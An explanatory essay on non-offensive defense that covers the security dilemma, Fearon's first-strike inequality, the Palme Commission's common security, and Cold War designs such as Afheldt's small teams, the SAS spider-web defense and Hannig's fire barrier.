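# Non-offensive defense: can AI-armed militaries build forces that repel attack without threatening one?

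## Why a state might strike first, and what common security proposed

Non-offensive defense is a proposal for armed forces that can defeat an invasion but cannot carry one out. European peace researchers and some military officers developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, when two nuclear-armed alliances faced each other across a divided Germany and many people feared that a crisis could lead to a war nobody had chosen. They reasoned that a country that plainly cannot invade gives its rival no reason to attack out of fear. Drones and AI have revived the debate because machines that could stop an invading army cheaply might also strike deep inside a neighbor's territory.

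Some governments attack because they want what another state has, and a victim's harmless appearance will not deter them. Others attack because they are afraid of what will happen if they wait. Non-offensive defense assumes that this fear causes some wars, and it aims to reduce it. Fear alone could start a war between two governments that would both rather have peace.

### The security dilemma

No authority enforces the promises states make to one another, so each state has to see to its own safety. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), argues that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer leave other states less safe. Within a country, by contrast, a householder can put bars on the windows and threaten only burglars. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a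 navy of that size could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built its own fleet, the British foreign secretary complained that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the complaint half right, because the German fleet was an anti-British weapon but the British overlooked how exposed Germany already was.

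A state might strike first even if no government involved is stupid or malicious. Jervis (2001) points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that a government certain of its neighbor's good intentions today cannot be certain of them in ten years, and cannot guarantee what its own will be then.

Still, mutual fear explains an arms race more easily than it explains a war. War harms everyone who fights it, so two frightened governments should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that most accounts of the security dilemma describe suspicion and weapons but don't explain what stopped the two sides from reaching a bargain. His own explanation rests partly on the advantage of attacking first.

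### When striking first pays

Analysts call a situation crisis-stable when neither side would gain by attacking first in a crisis. People say "the offense has the advantage" about both crises and arms races, but Jervis separates the two meanings. In an arms race, it means that a dollar spent on attack buys more than a dollar spent on defense, which mostly affects how fast states arm. In a crisis, it means that states do better to attack than to wait with the forces they already have, which affects what they do once tension rises. In the summer of 1914, the continental armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization, so they rushed at each other. The same countries' navies knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns would punish an attacker, so they prepared to defend.

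Fearon's model measures the temptation to strike first. In the model, states A and B dispute something divisible, such as territory, with a total value of 1. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, the winner takes everything, and the war costs them c_A and c_B, each expressed as a share of the total value. Neither state is assumed to like or dislike risk for its own sake.

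If the order of attack makes no difference and A wins a war over a prize worth 1 with probability p, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B, where c_A and c_B are their costs of fighting. Both sides do better than war under any division that gives A a share x between p − c_A and p + c_B, and such a division always exists because the costs are positive. In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 or each pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

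Now let the order matter. Write p_f for A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and p_s for A's chance if B does. A will leave a settlement alone only if its share is worth at least as much as a surprise attack:

x ≥ p_f − c_A

B wins with probability 1 − p_s when B attacks first, so B will leave the settlement alone only if 1 − x ≥ 1 − p_s − c_B, which rearranges to:

x ≤ p_s + c_B

Some x can satisfy both conditions only if p_f − c_A is no greater than p_s + c_B. Moving the terms around gives the inequality that matters for the whole subject:

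p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B

On the left is the first-strike incentive, the improvement in a state's odds from attacking rather than being attacked. On the right are the combined costs of war. (At exact equality a single division survives, and both sides are indifferent between keeping it and attacking.)

If fighting costs each side 0.15 of the stake, the right-hand side is 0.30. Suppose the side that attacks first wins seven times in ten. Then p_f is 0.7, p_s is 0.3, and the incentive is 0.40. A will accept no less than 0.55 of the stake and B will let A have no more than 0.45, so no division holds. If attacking first raises the probability of winning only from 0.45 to 0.55, the incentive is 0.10, and any division that gives A between 0.40 and 0.60 will hold.

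Even in the failing case, there is an agreement both states would prefer to war. If both attacked at once with even odds, each could expect 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 from the war, less than the 0.5 it would get from an equal split. But a state that accepts half can expect 0.55 from breaking the agreement with a surprise attack, and its rival knows this. Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace but cannot trust each other not to shoot from behind. The prospect of future dealings does not solve the problem, because the one who gets shot cannot retaliate later.

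Threats of retaliation, especially nuclear ones, restore the inequality by raising the costs on the right, while non-offensive defense tries to restore it by shrinking the gap on the left.

Fearon is careful about how much this explains. The problem arises only if attacking first improves the odds of winning. If it only reduces the attacker's losses, the range of workable settlements narrows, but no settlement becomes impossible to trust. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, war may become frightening enough to widen the range. Fearon also doubts that leaders often face the extreme case in which every settlement fails. The leaders of 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of moving first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. During the crisis, the military case for speed came up late and competed with political reasons for letting the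 other side start. Fearon's more modest claim, which seems the right one to use here, is that a large first-strike incentive leaves less room for a settlement and so makes every other cause of war more dangerous.

### Pre-emption and prevention

Fear can lead a state to launch two kinds of attack, which need different remedies. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes an enemy is about to strike. It attacks preventively when no strike is imminent but it expects the military balance to be worse for it later. The inequality above describes pre-emption.

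Fearon models preventive war as a bargaining problem that runs over time. In a simple example, A and B divide the same stake every year and value each year at nine-tenths of the year before, so holding the whole stake forever is worth 10. A's chance of winning a war is 0.4 now and will be 0.6 from next year on. In a war, B would suffer losses equal to one year's full stake. If B fights today, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If it waits, A will demand 0.7 of the stake every year, the most B will accept without fighting. That leaves B with 0.3 a year, worth 2.7 today. Even if A gives B the whole stake this year, B gets only 3.7 in all. So B attacks, although both would be better off if A could commit to demanding less later. A can't, because once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise.

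Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more in practice than pre-emptive ones, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgment that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind both motives; a successful surprise attack is such a shift within a few days. The difference still complicates the design of a military posture. Forces that give no advantage to whoever strikes first may calm a crisis but do little to reassure a government that expects to be much weaker in ten years, unless its rival's growing strength also cannot be used against it.

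### Jervis's four situations

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether an outsider can tell a force built for one from a force built for the other. These two factors combine to give four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces for attack and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | The dilemma persists, but peaceful states can often be safe at the same time |
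| **Forces for attack and defense can be told apart** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks most of history belongs in the top right: attacking is usually harder than defending, but states back their fortresses with mobile armies that could also attack. Non-offensive defense tries to reach the bottom right.

Planners are tempted to strike first by what they believe about the odds, even when they are wrong. Jervis discusses Europe before 1914, where leaders believed that attack had a big advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces. Those beliefs put them close to the worst case, although trenches and machine guns already favored the defender. Jervis argues that if the leaders had understood their own weapons, they would have been in the safest of the four situations, and in a crisis would have rushed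 to their own trenches.

The other variable is how easily offensive forces can be told apart from defensive ones. The disarmament conferences between the world wars struggled repeatedly with this distinction. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon was offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you were looking at. Jervis concedes that no clean definition exists and settles for asking whether a weapon keeps others out without being able to enter their land. Fixed fortifications pass this test easily. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive too, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Even a line of forts can free an army to attack somewhere else, as Germany's western defenses did in the 1930s.

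Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, notes that the European writers on non-offensive defense took the same basic approach as this theory, although they do not seem to have drawn on it.

### Europe at the start of the 1980s

NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact faced each other in Germany. NATO planned to stop an attack close to the border between the two German states and, if its lines broke, to use nuclear weapons first. The Warsaw Pact planned to fight a European war by driving armored forces quickly westward. Each alliance could call its own intentions defensive while citing the other's plans and forces as grounds for alarm. NATO had brought nuclear weapons into Europe to make up for what it saw as weaker conventional forces, and the short-range ones near the front were likely to be used early in any fighting.

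The dispute became public over new missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union had been deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO governments decided to station 572 new American missiles there from 1983, and offered to negotiate limits in the meantime. The Pershing IIs among them could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes, leaving Soviet commanders very little time to judge whether a warning was real. Protest spread across Western Europe, and the proposal for nuclear-weapon-free zones "captured the popular imagination", according to Pugwash and SIPRI's *Nuclear Disengagement in Europe* (1983).

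Whether fear drove the conflict is still debated. Reassurance could have helped if it did, but might only have encouraged a side bent on expansion. Jervis shows that fear and expansionism are hard to tell apart even with the archives open. Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to press the Americans over West Berlin. That looks offensive, but he wanted to press them largely to prop up East Germany and keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, which look like defensive aims.

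### What the Palme Commission proposed

The Independent Commission on Disarmament and Security Issues began work in September 1980 under Olof Palme, a former prime minister of Sweden. Its members served as individuals and came from both alliances, neutral states and the developing world. They included Georgi Arbatov from the Soviet Union, the West German Social Democrat Egon Bahr and the former American secretary of state Cyrus Vance. The commission adopted its report, *Common Security*, on 25 April 1982.

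The central idea of common security is that no country can make itself safe for long by its own decisions about weapons alone. Its safety also depends on how its adversaries respond, so it has to find security together with them. SIPRI's *Policies for Common Security* (1985), the record of a conference held to test the idea, describes it in similar terms. Nuclear weapons gave the argument its force. In *Statement by Mr. Olof Palme* (1982), his speech presenting the common security report to the United Nations, Palme said that political and ideological opponents "can survive only together".

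The Commission's practical program was more cautious. Its measures were meant to take effect within two to five years, and Palme stressed that governments could adopt them without giving up their basic convictions. The Commission wanted bans on nuclear tests and chemical weapons, and a larger role for the United Nations in preventing border wars in the Third World. In Europe, it wanted the alliances to use talks already under way in Vienna to agree on rough parity in conventional forces. As part of that agreement, they would withdraw battlefield nuclear weapons from a zone along the front and allow a limited number of on-site inspections when one side challenged the other.

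Critics said the weapons could quickly be brought back. Palme agreed that this was probably true but defended the zone as a way to build confidence and reduce the pressure to use such weapons early. The British government was not persuaded. Lord Kennet asked a minister, Lord Belstead, whether he agreed that the zone, 150 kilometers wide on each side of the Iron Curtain, was one of the report's most interesting proposals, and Belstead said he did not (Hansard, 1982).

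Supporters of common security disagreed about what it required. Some saw it only as cooperation among adversaries. On this view, a government still pursues its own interest, but it thinks at least two moves ahead and forgoes a weapon if the rival's likely response would leave it worse off. It doesn't need to like the rival or create new institutions, and it can keep its nuclear deterrent. Idealists wanted governments to put the common good ahead of national advantage and hand some of their sovereignty to international bodies.

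The report supports both camps. Much of its case rests on self-interest. But the Palme Commission's *Sécurité collective* (1983), the text as the United Nations reprinted it in French, also envisions an international order that outlaws war and reduces armaments until none are left, and it predicts that states will go on arming until a central authority can enforce the law. Non-offensive defense needs the more modest reading, which asks a government only to see that a frightened rival endangers it. Soviet leaders could consider that idea too, and Mikhail Gorbachev later adopted it.

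Parity, however, does not remove the temptation to strike first. Both worked cases above involve evenly matched states, yet no settlement holds in one and a wide range holds in the other. The cases differ only in how much each side gains by moving first. Two equal tank armies on a border, each able to overrun the other in a surprise attack, have parity but fail Fearon's test. To pass it, the two states would have to change what their forces can do as well as how many they have.

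## The case for forces that can defend but not invade

Horst Afheldt, the West German researcher who has the best claim to have invented non-offensive defense, started from nuclear strategy. Theorists there had argued that two nuclear powers are safest when neither can destroy the other's weapons in a surprise attack. The most dangerous weapons to own are missiles that threaten the enemy's missiles and are themselves easy to hit, because the enemy then has a reason to destroy them and a chance of succeeding.

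Afheldt applied the same reasoning to armies and air forces. Bjørn Møller (1996) reduces Afheldt's argument to two rules in *Common Security and Non-Offensive Defence as Guidelines for Defence Planning*. A state's forces should pose no threat that would give an enemy a motive to pre-empt, and they should offer few concentrated targets worth striking first. Afheldt therefore wanted to spread very small units evenly across the country.

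In 1967, Egypt's air force was both threatening to Israel and vulnerable to attack. President Nasser had believed that a strong air force would make his country safer. Fischer (1990) writes in *Lessons from Munich and Sarajevo* that Israel was so afraid of it that when tension rose, it destroyed the Egyptian planes in a surprise attack. Shorter-ranged planes would have threatened Israel less, and scattering them among many shelters would have made them harder to destroy in a single attack.

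Posing no threat reassures only a rival that fears attack, while dispersing forces also helps against a would-be conqueror, who prefers to begin by destroying the defenders. Møller treats the no-threat rule as the more important, and the whole school of thought grew from it. Fischer describes the two aims as messages that a defender must send, first that an attack cannot succeed and second that a state that does not attack has nothing to fear. He thinks governments work hard at the first message and neglect the second.

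Fischer also expects such forces to make a war easier to stop. If the defender stops fighting at its own border, invading troops are safe once they go home. But when each side plans to push the fighting onto the other's soil, pulling back risks defeat, and a small border clash can grow into a large war. In the 1980s NATO planned to hit command posts and staging areas deep inside Eastern Europe. Science for Peace's *The Non-Offensive Defense of Europe*, a commentary from the end of that decade, objects that such plans depended on striking very early, so a misread signal could have led NATO to attack first.

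Afheldt also put the idea in moral terms, asking governments to arm only in a way that could serve as a rule for every state. Lutz Unterseher, who belonged to a West German study group that developed Afheldt's designs in the 1980s, traces this rule to Immanuel Kant in *Ukraine*, his 2024 book applying the designs to that country. Kant held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. A large tank army fails the test, since few governments would want their neighbors to have one too, but a state that meets the test may still have neighbors that don't.

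### Weapons or whole postures

Møller defines non-offensive defense in two ways. In absolute terms, it is a strategy and posture with enough defensive strength and no offensive capability. In relative terms, it is a process in which a state becomes better at defending while becoming less able to attack. Few armies with trucks and fuel would meet the absolute definition. Governments can act on the relative definition, but it sets no threshold for having done enough. A state that trims a huge invasion force and lays some minefields would meet it, even though its neighbor may still be in great danger.

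Møller thinks no weapon is defensive in itself, since invaders need air defenses too, as Egypt did in 1973. He therefore rejects the description, common among critics, of non-offensive defense as a plan to keep defensive weapons and scrap offensive ones. Judging a force also requires knowing whom it faces and where. Vietnam, in his example, could attack Cambodia but not China. A large offensive in Europe required heavy armor, while in other regions much lighter forces might be enough to invade, and heavy ones might get stuck for lack of roads.

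So he looks for the difference between offense and defense in strategies and whole postures. An offensive strategy takes the war to the enemy. A defensive strategy aims to expel the attacker and restore the prewar situation. It allows counterattacks, because soldiers who always let the enemy strike first would lose. A posture is offensive if it would let the state carry out an offensive strategy, which depends on supply and personnel as well as weapons.

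Non-offensive defense has to rely more on posture than on strategy. A government can change its strategy in an afternoon, and its neighbor may never see the new orders. Building the supply columns for an invasion takes far longer.

The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung started instead with the hardware. *Transarmament* (Galtung 1984) sorts weapon systems by their range and by how large an area they destroy. A system counts as defensive only if both are small, because it is then useful essentially only on its owner's territory. All other systems are offensive. An anti-tank missile with a range of a few kilometers is defensive. A precise cruise missile destroys little but is offensive because of its long range. A nuclear artillery shell has a short range but is also offensive, presumably because no government would want to use it among its own towns. A long-range nuclear missile is offensive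 on both counts.

Galtung distinguishes defensive from offensive systems by their objective properties, not by what their owners declare or others perceive. He again separates postures by capability rather than intention in *Les formes alternatives de défense* (1989).

Anti-aircraft guns are the obvious difficulty, because they can also travel with an invading column. The best answer is to judge the gun together with its mount, so that a gun set in concrete beside a power station passes the test but the same gun on a tracked vehicle fails. Applied this strictly, the test excludes any system that its owner could convert for use abroad, even if the owner promises not to. It also excludes much of what an ordinary army needs.

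Galtung himself saw a more serious problem. A defender needs some ability to hit enemy forces and supplies before they reach the fighting (interdiction), but weapons that can do this are offensive by his own criterion. He concludes that whether a force is defensive must depend on its overall posture, a position close to Møller's. He would also broaden that posture by combining regular troops with paramilitary defense and nonmilitary resistance.

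His test is still a useful first screen, because range is easier to measure than strategy. It can also limit the exception. Unterseher accepts precision artillery with a range of around 70 kilometers for use against forces that matter directly to the battle, and warns against relying on strikes deep inside enemy territory. But a gun with that range at the border can hit targets 70 kilometers inside the neighboring state.

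When Mikhail Gorbachev announced a more defensive Soviet posture in 1988, Henry Kissinger objected that tanks can be used for either attack or defense. Fischer replied that the existence of gray does not erase the difference between light and dark. His reply is a fair answer to the claim that no two forces can be compared, but it is less helpful to negotiators, who have to decide how much ambiguity to allow.

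### Mutual defensive superiority

Parity alone does not remove the temptation to strike first. The Danish researcher Anders Boserup argued in 1988 that stability depends much more on both sides being stronger in defense than in offense. Science for Peace reports that he found neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact met this standard, because both had built forces suited to fast, deep attacks.

Møller uses the name "mutual defensive superiority" and writes the condition as a pair of inequalities. Let O stand for the strength of the attack a state can mount, and D for the strength of the attack it can beat off:

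D_A > O_B and D_B > O_A

A's defense must exceed B's offense, and B's defense must exceed A's offense. Nothing in the condition requires A and B to be equal.

Four situations with invented numbers show how this works. D measures the size of attack a state can repel even when caught by surprise.

| | A's offense | A's defense | B's offense | B's defense | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal tank armies** | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 | Whoever strikes first wins |
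| **Both rebuild for defense** | 40 | 120 | 40 | 120 | Neither can invade |
| **Only A rebuilds, and does it well** | 40 | 120 | 100 | 80 | Neither can invade |
| **Only A rebuilds, and does it badly** | 40 | 90 | 100 | 80 | B can invade A |

The tank armies are equal, and each government knows that it will lose if it waits too long. When both rebuild for defense, their forces are still equal, but a surprise attack by either side fails by a wide margin. The third row is also stable, even though A can mount less than half the attack that B can. In Fearon's terms, the incentive to strike first has shrunk.

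The third row is fragile, however, because A's planners have to estimate B's offensive strength, and military planners tend to assume the worst. If B's true figure is 125 instead of 100, A's defense of 120 is too weak. In the second row, B's offense would have to be more than three times the estimate to endanger A. So one state can create mutual defensive superiority by itself, but the condition is much easier to trust when both have cut their ability to attack.

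Such a defense also has to last. Stephen Flanagan of the Pentagon's National Defense University accepted that it might suit the Soviet leaders of 1988, but he worried about what would happen if the Soviet Union returned to its earlier behavior. Science for Peace answers that rebuilding an invasion force would take longer than adjusting a defense to meet it. The numbers lend this some support, because in the second row B would have to triple its offense while A stood still. But the argument depends on how long the rebuilding and the adjustment would each take, and Science for Peace estimates neither. Unterseher also argues that a strong, harmless and hard-to-hit defense removes the motive for preventive war only if it seems likely to last.

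Differences in size are harder to deal with. A large country needs to move troops over long distances to defend its own territory, and Møller admits that this mobility almost inevitably gives it some ability to invade small neighbors. A big state that has cut its offense to 40 could still conquer one whose whole defense is worth 30. Møller thinks small states therefore need outside help, through alliances or collective security, in which states promise to act together against any aggressor. But the helpers have to be able to travel, and they have to attack if they are to retake lost land. He proposes dividing these capabilities among countries. One might supply aircraft and another transport, so that they could mount an offensive together but not alone.

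### Can a state cut offense without weakening its defense?

The third and fourth rows of the table differ only in how well A can defend itself after giving up most of its offense. Møller grants that if cutting offense always weakened defense, many states should refuse to do it, especially those facing a deliberate attack. He argues that it generally doesn't have to, because defense is the stronger form of combat, a claim that comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832.

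The oldest argument for such forces is that a defender fights on home ground. An attacker has only the army it brings, while a defender also has rivers, mountains, ditches, walls and a friendly population. It can store ammunition and fuel where it will need them and train its troops on the land where they will fight. Unterseher finds the same advantages in the air over Britain in 1940. The Royal Air Force had about 550 modern single-seat fighters against more than 700 German ones. But its planes had less distance to fly and could fight for longer, radar and observers told commanders where the Germans were, and British pilots who parachuted from damaged planes could fly again.

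All of this is good evidence that defending takes fewer resources than attacking, but weaker evidence for giving up the means of attack, because home ground helps every defender, including one that also has an invasion force. Britain had bombers in 1940, and scrapping them would not have shortened its pilots' flight to the battle. Møller partly allows for this when he says that the defense is only potentially stronger and needs skill and specialization to realize the advantage.

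Specializing in defense does help a force that fights from prepared positions. Finland met the Soviet invasion of 1939 with successive lines of field fortifications and small, mobile infantry teams that knew the terrain. Unterseher puts Soviet casualties at more than 200,000 and Finnish ones at about an eighth of that. The Soviet Union still broke through in the end and got the territory it had demanded. But Finland's preparation had greatly increased Soviet losses, and Unterseher believes the memory of those losses discouraged a second invasion later in the Second World War.

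France's Maginot Line is the standard counterexample, since German forces went around it in 1940. Fischer compares it to an eggshell, worthless once broken or bypassed, and says a good defense should be like solid rock, as hard to get through in the middle as at the surface. Such a defense is expensive because the attacker chooses where to go, so many of the troops and obstacles spread through a country will never meet a concentrated attack. Unterseher's group had this problem with its own early design and turned to reservists to keep the cost down.

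Dispersal is harder to justify. In Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat with aimed fire, a force's fighting strength is proportional to the square of its numbers. Suppose 100 attackers meet 100 equally good defenders who have split into ten groups of ten. If the attackers can fight the groups one at a time, they destroy all ten and have √(100² − 10 × 10²), or about 95, men left. If all ten groups can fire on the attackers at once, the fight is even.

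Møller answers that scattered troops can still concentrate their fire. He also quotes the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, who argued that spreading out one's own forces leads the enemy to spread out too, which creates weak points to concentrate against. Concentrating fire from scattered positions works if the weapons have enough range. Ten groups in a line, five kilometers apart, cover 45 kilometers, and the outermost need a range of about 23 kilometers to hit an enemy in the middle. Near a border, those weapons can hit targets in the next country. Afheldt's rule about targets is therefore in tension with his rule about threats and with Galtung's preference for short ranges.

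Specialization also saves money. A state that will fight only at home does not need ships and aircraft to carry an army abroad, or long-range missiles and the intelligence network to aim them. It also needs less armor and mobile air defense for advancing under fire. Møller points out that all of these are very costly. Unterseher gives the example of a guided weapon costing $1.5 million that destroys a fuel depot worth $250,000, which the enemy can rebuild within a week.

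How much a country really saves depends on what it gives up. A small country can give up transport ships with almost no loss to its defense at home, but it needs some armor and mobile air defense to counterattack on its own soil. Fischer says that a non-offensive posture costs less overall, and cites military spending of 2.5 percent of national product in Europe's neutral countries against 3.3 percent in the non-nuclear members of NATO. The gap may have other causes, since neutral states had no allies to help defend and some of them lay behind NATO's front line.

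Clausewitz thought defense was superior, but he also thought a successful defense should turn quickly into an attack, a "flashing sword of retaliation". He wrote that anyone who left this out would never understand why defense was superior. Unterseher thinks he was wrong, and that he abandoned his own better idea of a limited war under political control, in which a successful defense creates a pause for negotiation. That is a reasonable political argument, but it means advocates cannot rest their military case on Clausewitz's authority.

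How much defense a state must add with the savings from cutting its offense depends on what its rival does. In the table, a state that rebuilds alone gives up 60 points of offense and must gain more than 20 points of defense to be safe against an unchanged opponent. If both sides cut their offense to 40, neither has to gain any defense. Each could even lose almost half of its original 80 points of defense and still repel the other. A state that acts alone therefore relies most on the claim that giving up the ability to attack lets it defend itself better. Several advocates nevertheless urged NATO to act alone in the 1980s, arguing that a defensive strategy was the most effective one. Møller, who shared their aims, thought they had addressed the wrong alliance, because the Soviet Union had the more offensive strategy.

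## How such forces were to be built

West German researchers and officers turned these principles into plans with unit sizes, distances and lists of weapons. The quarrel over new American missiles had led many people to question NATO's reliance on nuclear weapons, and Dean (1987), in *Alternative Defense*, describes a steady stream of proposals to reorganize the alliance's forces. Malmgren (1964), in *A Forward-Pause Defense for Europe*, had already suggested that NATO trade some of its ability to attack for fixed defenses near the border, with mobile reserves behind them. He thought this might alarm the Soviet Union less, and that it would give NATO warning by forcing an attacker to gather its troops in one place.

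The later designs differed most over tanks. Some eliminated them, while others kept them but limited where or how fast they could move.

### Afheldt's network of small teams

Afheldt's first design, from 1976, had no tank units. He wanted to cover West Germany with small teams of "techno-commandos", light infantry who relied on advanced anti-tank weapons and stayed in their own districts. Guided anti-tank missiles had done well in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, and Møller, Däniker and colleagues (1998), in *Non-Offensive Defence in the Middle East?*, credit this with starting the wider interest in non-offensive defense.

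An armored column that crossed the border would face scattered teams rather than a front line it could break. The nearest teams would fire on it from cover, supported by weapons farther away. If the column drove past them, it would meet more teams on the next stretch of road and keep losing vehicles as it advanced. Troops like these cannot invade because they have no means of taking and holding foreign land.

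A defense built on light infantry has no good way of retaking lost territory. If an invading column stopped halfway and dug in, the infantry would have to attack it across open ground. In 1983, Afheldt offered a transitional version that included mobile armored units. In *After Conventional Cuts*, Conetta and Knight (1990) call this version the "porcupine defense". They prefer designs that mix light and heavy troops because a mixed force can respond to an unforeseen breakthrough.

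### The spider and the web

Unterseher's Study Group on Alternative Security Policy (SAS) kept the network and put tanks inside it. The Dutch physicist Egbert Boeker called the result a "spider in the web". The web is a fixed network of infantry, and the spider is a smaller force that moves around within it.

*The spiderweb defense* (Grin and Unterseher, 1988) assigns 450 infantry battalions to the web, about 300,000 soldiers, all of them West German. The spider, which is the mobile force, has 150 battalions, 70 from West Germany and 80 from its allies. Artillery and supply troops bring the mobile force to 200,000 soldiers. West Germany would need 800,000 soldiers in wartime, including reserves and rear guards, about 200,000 fewer than its existing plans required.

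Conetta and Knight give the distances:

| Distance from the border | The web | The mobile forces |
|---|---|---|
| **0 to 14 km** | Sensors and minefields | Cavalry may enter to fight |
| **14 to 50 km** | 150 battalions, all active-duty troops | Most of the cavalry, some infantry |
| **50 to 86 km** | 300 battalions, three-quarters reservists | Most of the tanks, some infantry |

A battalion in the forward half would have fewer than 700 soldiers to cover 144 square kilometers, or about five per square kilometer. They would fight in small teams, each with several hardened positions to move between. Their weapons would include mortars, mines, large automated bazookas and combat drones that an operator steered through a fiber-optic cable. If a neighboring unit needed help, they would try to support it with fire rather than send soldiers.

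Besides fighting, the web's troops would watch the enemy and send reports over buried cables, jam enemy sensors, and keep fuel and ammunition in many small camouflaged depots for the mobile units. The tanks could therefore travel with a much shorter supply train, and their commanders would know more about the invader than the invader knew about them.

The SAS planned mainly to stop a blitzkrieg, a fast armored offensive meant to get deep into a country before the defenders can react. The first invading units would run into the mined zone, where sensors would direct artillery and mortar fire onto them. Cavalry with anti-tank weapons might attack them there too. The survivors would then reach the infantry, where mines and obstacles would slow them and push them onto a few routes. The attackers would have to commit much of their strength early, which would show the defenders where the main attack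 was going.

By then the mobile units would have had time to gather. They would make short attacks on the sides of the columns and withdraw into the web, attacking more often as the columns slowed. Meanwhile, false signals, including devices that imitate moving vehicles, would make it hard for the invader to tell what lay ahead. Eventually the defenders would block the columns from the front, often partly with web infantry, and send their tanks around the side to surround the invaders.

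SAS analysts calculated in 1988 that this defense would defeat any likely Warsaw Pact attack within 35 to 45 kilometers of the border. The invaders would still be in the forward half of the web, where all the troops are on active duty. This matters because the reservists farther back would need up to a day to reach their posts. A few tactical simulations supported the SAS, but Conetta and Knight wanted many more, and field trials as well.

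The plan's supporters wanted so many reservists partly so that NATO would need fewer expensive tank units. NATO commanders argued that they could not cut their forces much even if the Warsaw Pact cut its own, because covering a front of a given length takes a minimum number of troops. Conetta and Knight reply that the minimum depends on what the troops are trying to do. Reservists can watch roads and guard depots, which leaves fewer jobs for tank units. The two American corps in West Germany had 56 tank, mechanized infantry and cavalry battalions. Adding 100 web battalions to their sectors would, on this estimate, let the United States withdraw at least a third of its mechanized force there.

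#### Could the spider leave the web?

Grin and Unterseher call their design "unambiguously defensive" because the mobile units could not operate outside the web, which would stop at the West German border. This is the most ingenious part of the plan, since it lets a defender keep tanks for counterattacks at home without having an army that can advance to Warsaw. But applied to all the forces in West Germany, the design has 2,350 tanks, 5,000 artillery pieces and mobile mortars, and 650 anti-tank helicopters. A Soviet general could count those weapons more easily than he could confirm that the supply trucks were missing.

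"Unambiguously" is therefore too strong. West Germany could have bought trucks, or taken them from civilian firms, and trained more supply troops. The forward depots would also have been close enough to the border to support a short attack across it. The design removes the ability to sustain a long offensive without months of visible preparation. "Months" is a guess, because neither Grin and Unterseher nor Conetta and Knight estimate how long the conversion would take.

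Critics worried more about the infantry, arguing that an attacker with enough guns could blast a corridor through the web. Conetta and Knight test this with Soviet planning tables, in which 100 tons of shells cause 3 percent losses in a battalion dug in over 7 square kilometers. A forward web battalion covers about twenty times that area. If losses fell in proportion, the same shelling would cause about 0.15 percent. Conetta and Knight assume 0.7 percent to be cautious. At that rate, causing 50 percent losses in one battalion would take a little over 7,000 tons of shells. A corridor 12 kilometers wide through the forward half of the web contains three battalions, and clearing it would use up most of the artillery ammunition available to a Soviet army.

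Instead of trying to destroy the teams with a long barrage, an attacker could use a shorter one to keep them under cover while its infantry cleared their positions one by one. Conetta and Knight agree that this is the more promising method. They expect many teams to survive, stay hidden and direct artillery onto the attacking infantry, which is plausible only if the communications survive too. They argue more convincingly that an army forced to stop and clear woods and villages on foot has already lost the speed that a blitzkrieg depends on.

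### Strongholds

Covering every district takes more soldiers than a country with long borders and a small army has. For such countries, especially in the Middle East, members of the SAS proposed defending only selected strongholds, usually on the approaches to the capital and other large cities. Weapons in the strongholds would cover some of the ground between them. An invader would have to attack a prepared position or take one of the routes the defenders had left open, where their mobile units would be waiting.

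A similar idea had circulated in NATO for decades. Malmgren reports a proposal to divide the alliance's 25 divisions in Europe into ten mobile ones for counterattacks and others that would hold a pattern of strong points. In the 1980s General John Galvin, NATO's commander, cited retired West German general Franz Uhle-Wettler's suggestion that light troops hold towns and forests while heavy units maneuvered around them. Galvin was not proposing to give up the ability to attack, and strongholds alone would not remove it. Garrisons can't invade, but they can free other troops to do so, as Germany's western defenses did in the 1930s. The design is defensive only if the mobile force is small or depends on the strongholds for supplies.

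The obvious weakness of an uneven defense is the land between its strong points. Malmgren's rule for such defenses is that an attacker should get the same return for its effort wherever it strikes, so a state can hold worthless ground lightly. The rule works if the defender knows what the attacker wants. A government that expects a march on its capital may have little to stop a neighbor that only wants a strip of land along the border.

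### Hannig's fire barrier

Norbert Hannig, a West German lieutenant colonel, wanted to stop an invasion at the border. A 1986 study of his has a title that means "defending without threatening". He proposed a "fire barrier", a zone along the frontier that the defenders would cover so heavily with fire that armored vehicles could not cross it. Similar plans add fortifications and fixed obstacles.

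The barrier was meant to stop an attack in the first hours of a war. As vehicles entered the zone, sensors would detect them, and missiles and other weapons behind the zone would fire on them. Much of the detection and firing would be automatic. The defenders would not give up land to gain time, which mattered in West Germany because a defense in depth meant fighting among German towns.

Hannig's design has no mobile ground forces that could take and hold territory. Møller and his colleagues conclude that such a defense may be entirely non-offensive even if it includes aircraft and long-range missiles, because nobody can occupy a country from the air. But these weapons can still threaten a country without occupying it, as Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in 1967 showed. A fire barrier with long-range weapons would therefore be unable to invade but would still break Afheldt's rule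 against posing a threat.

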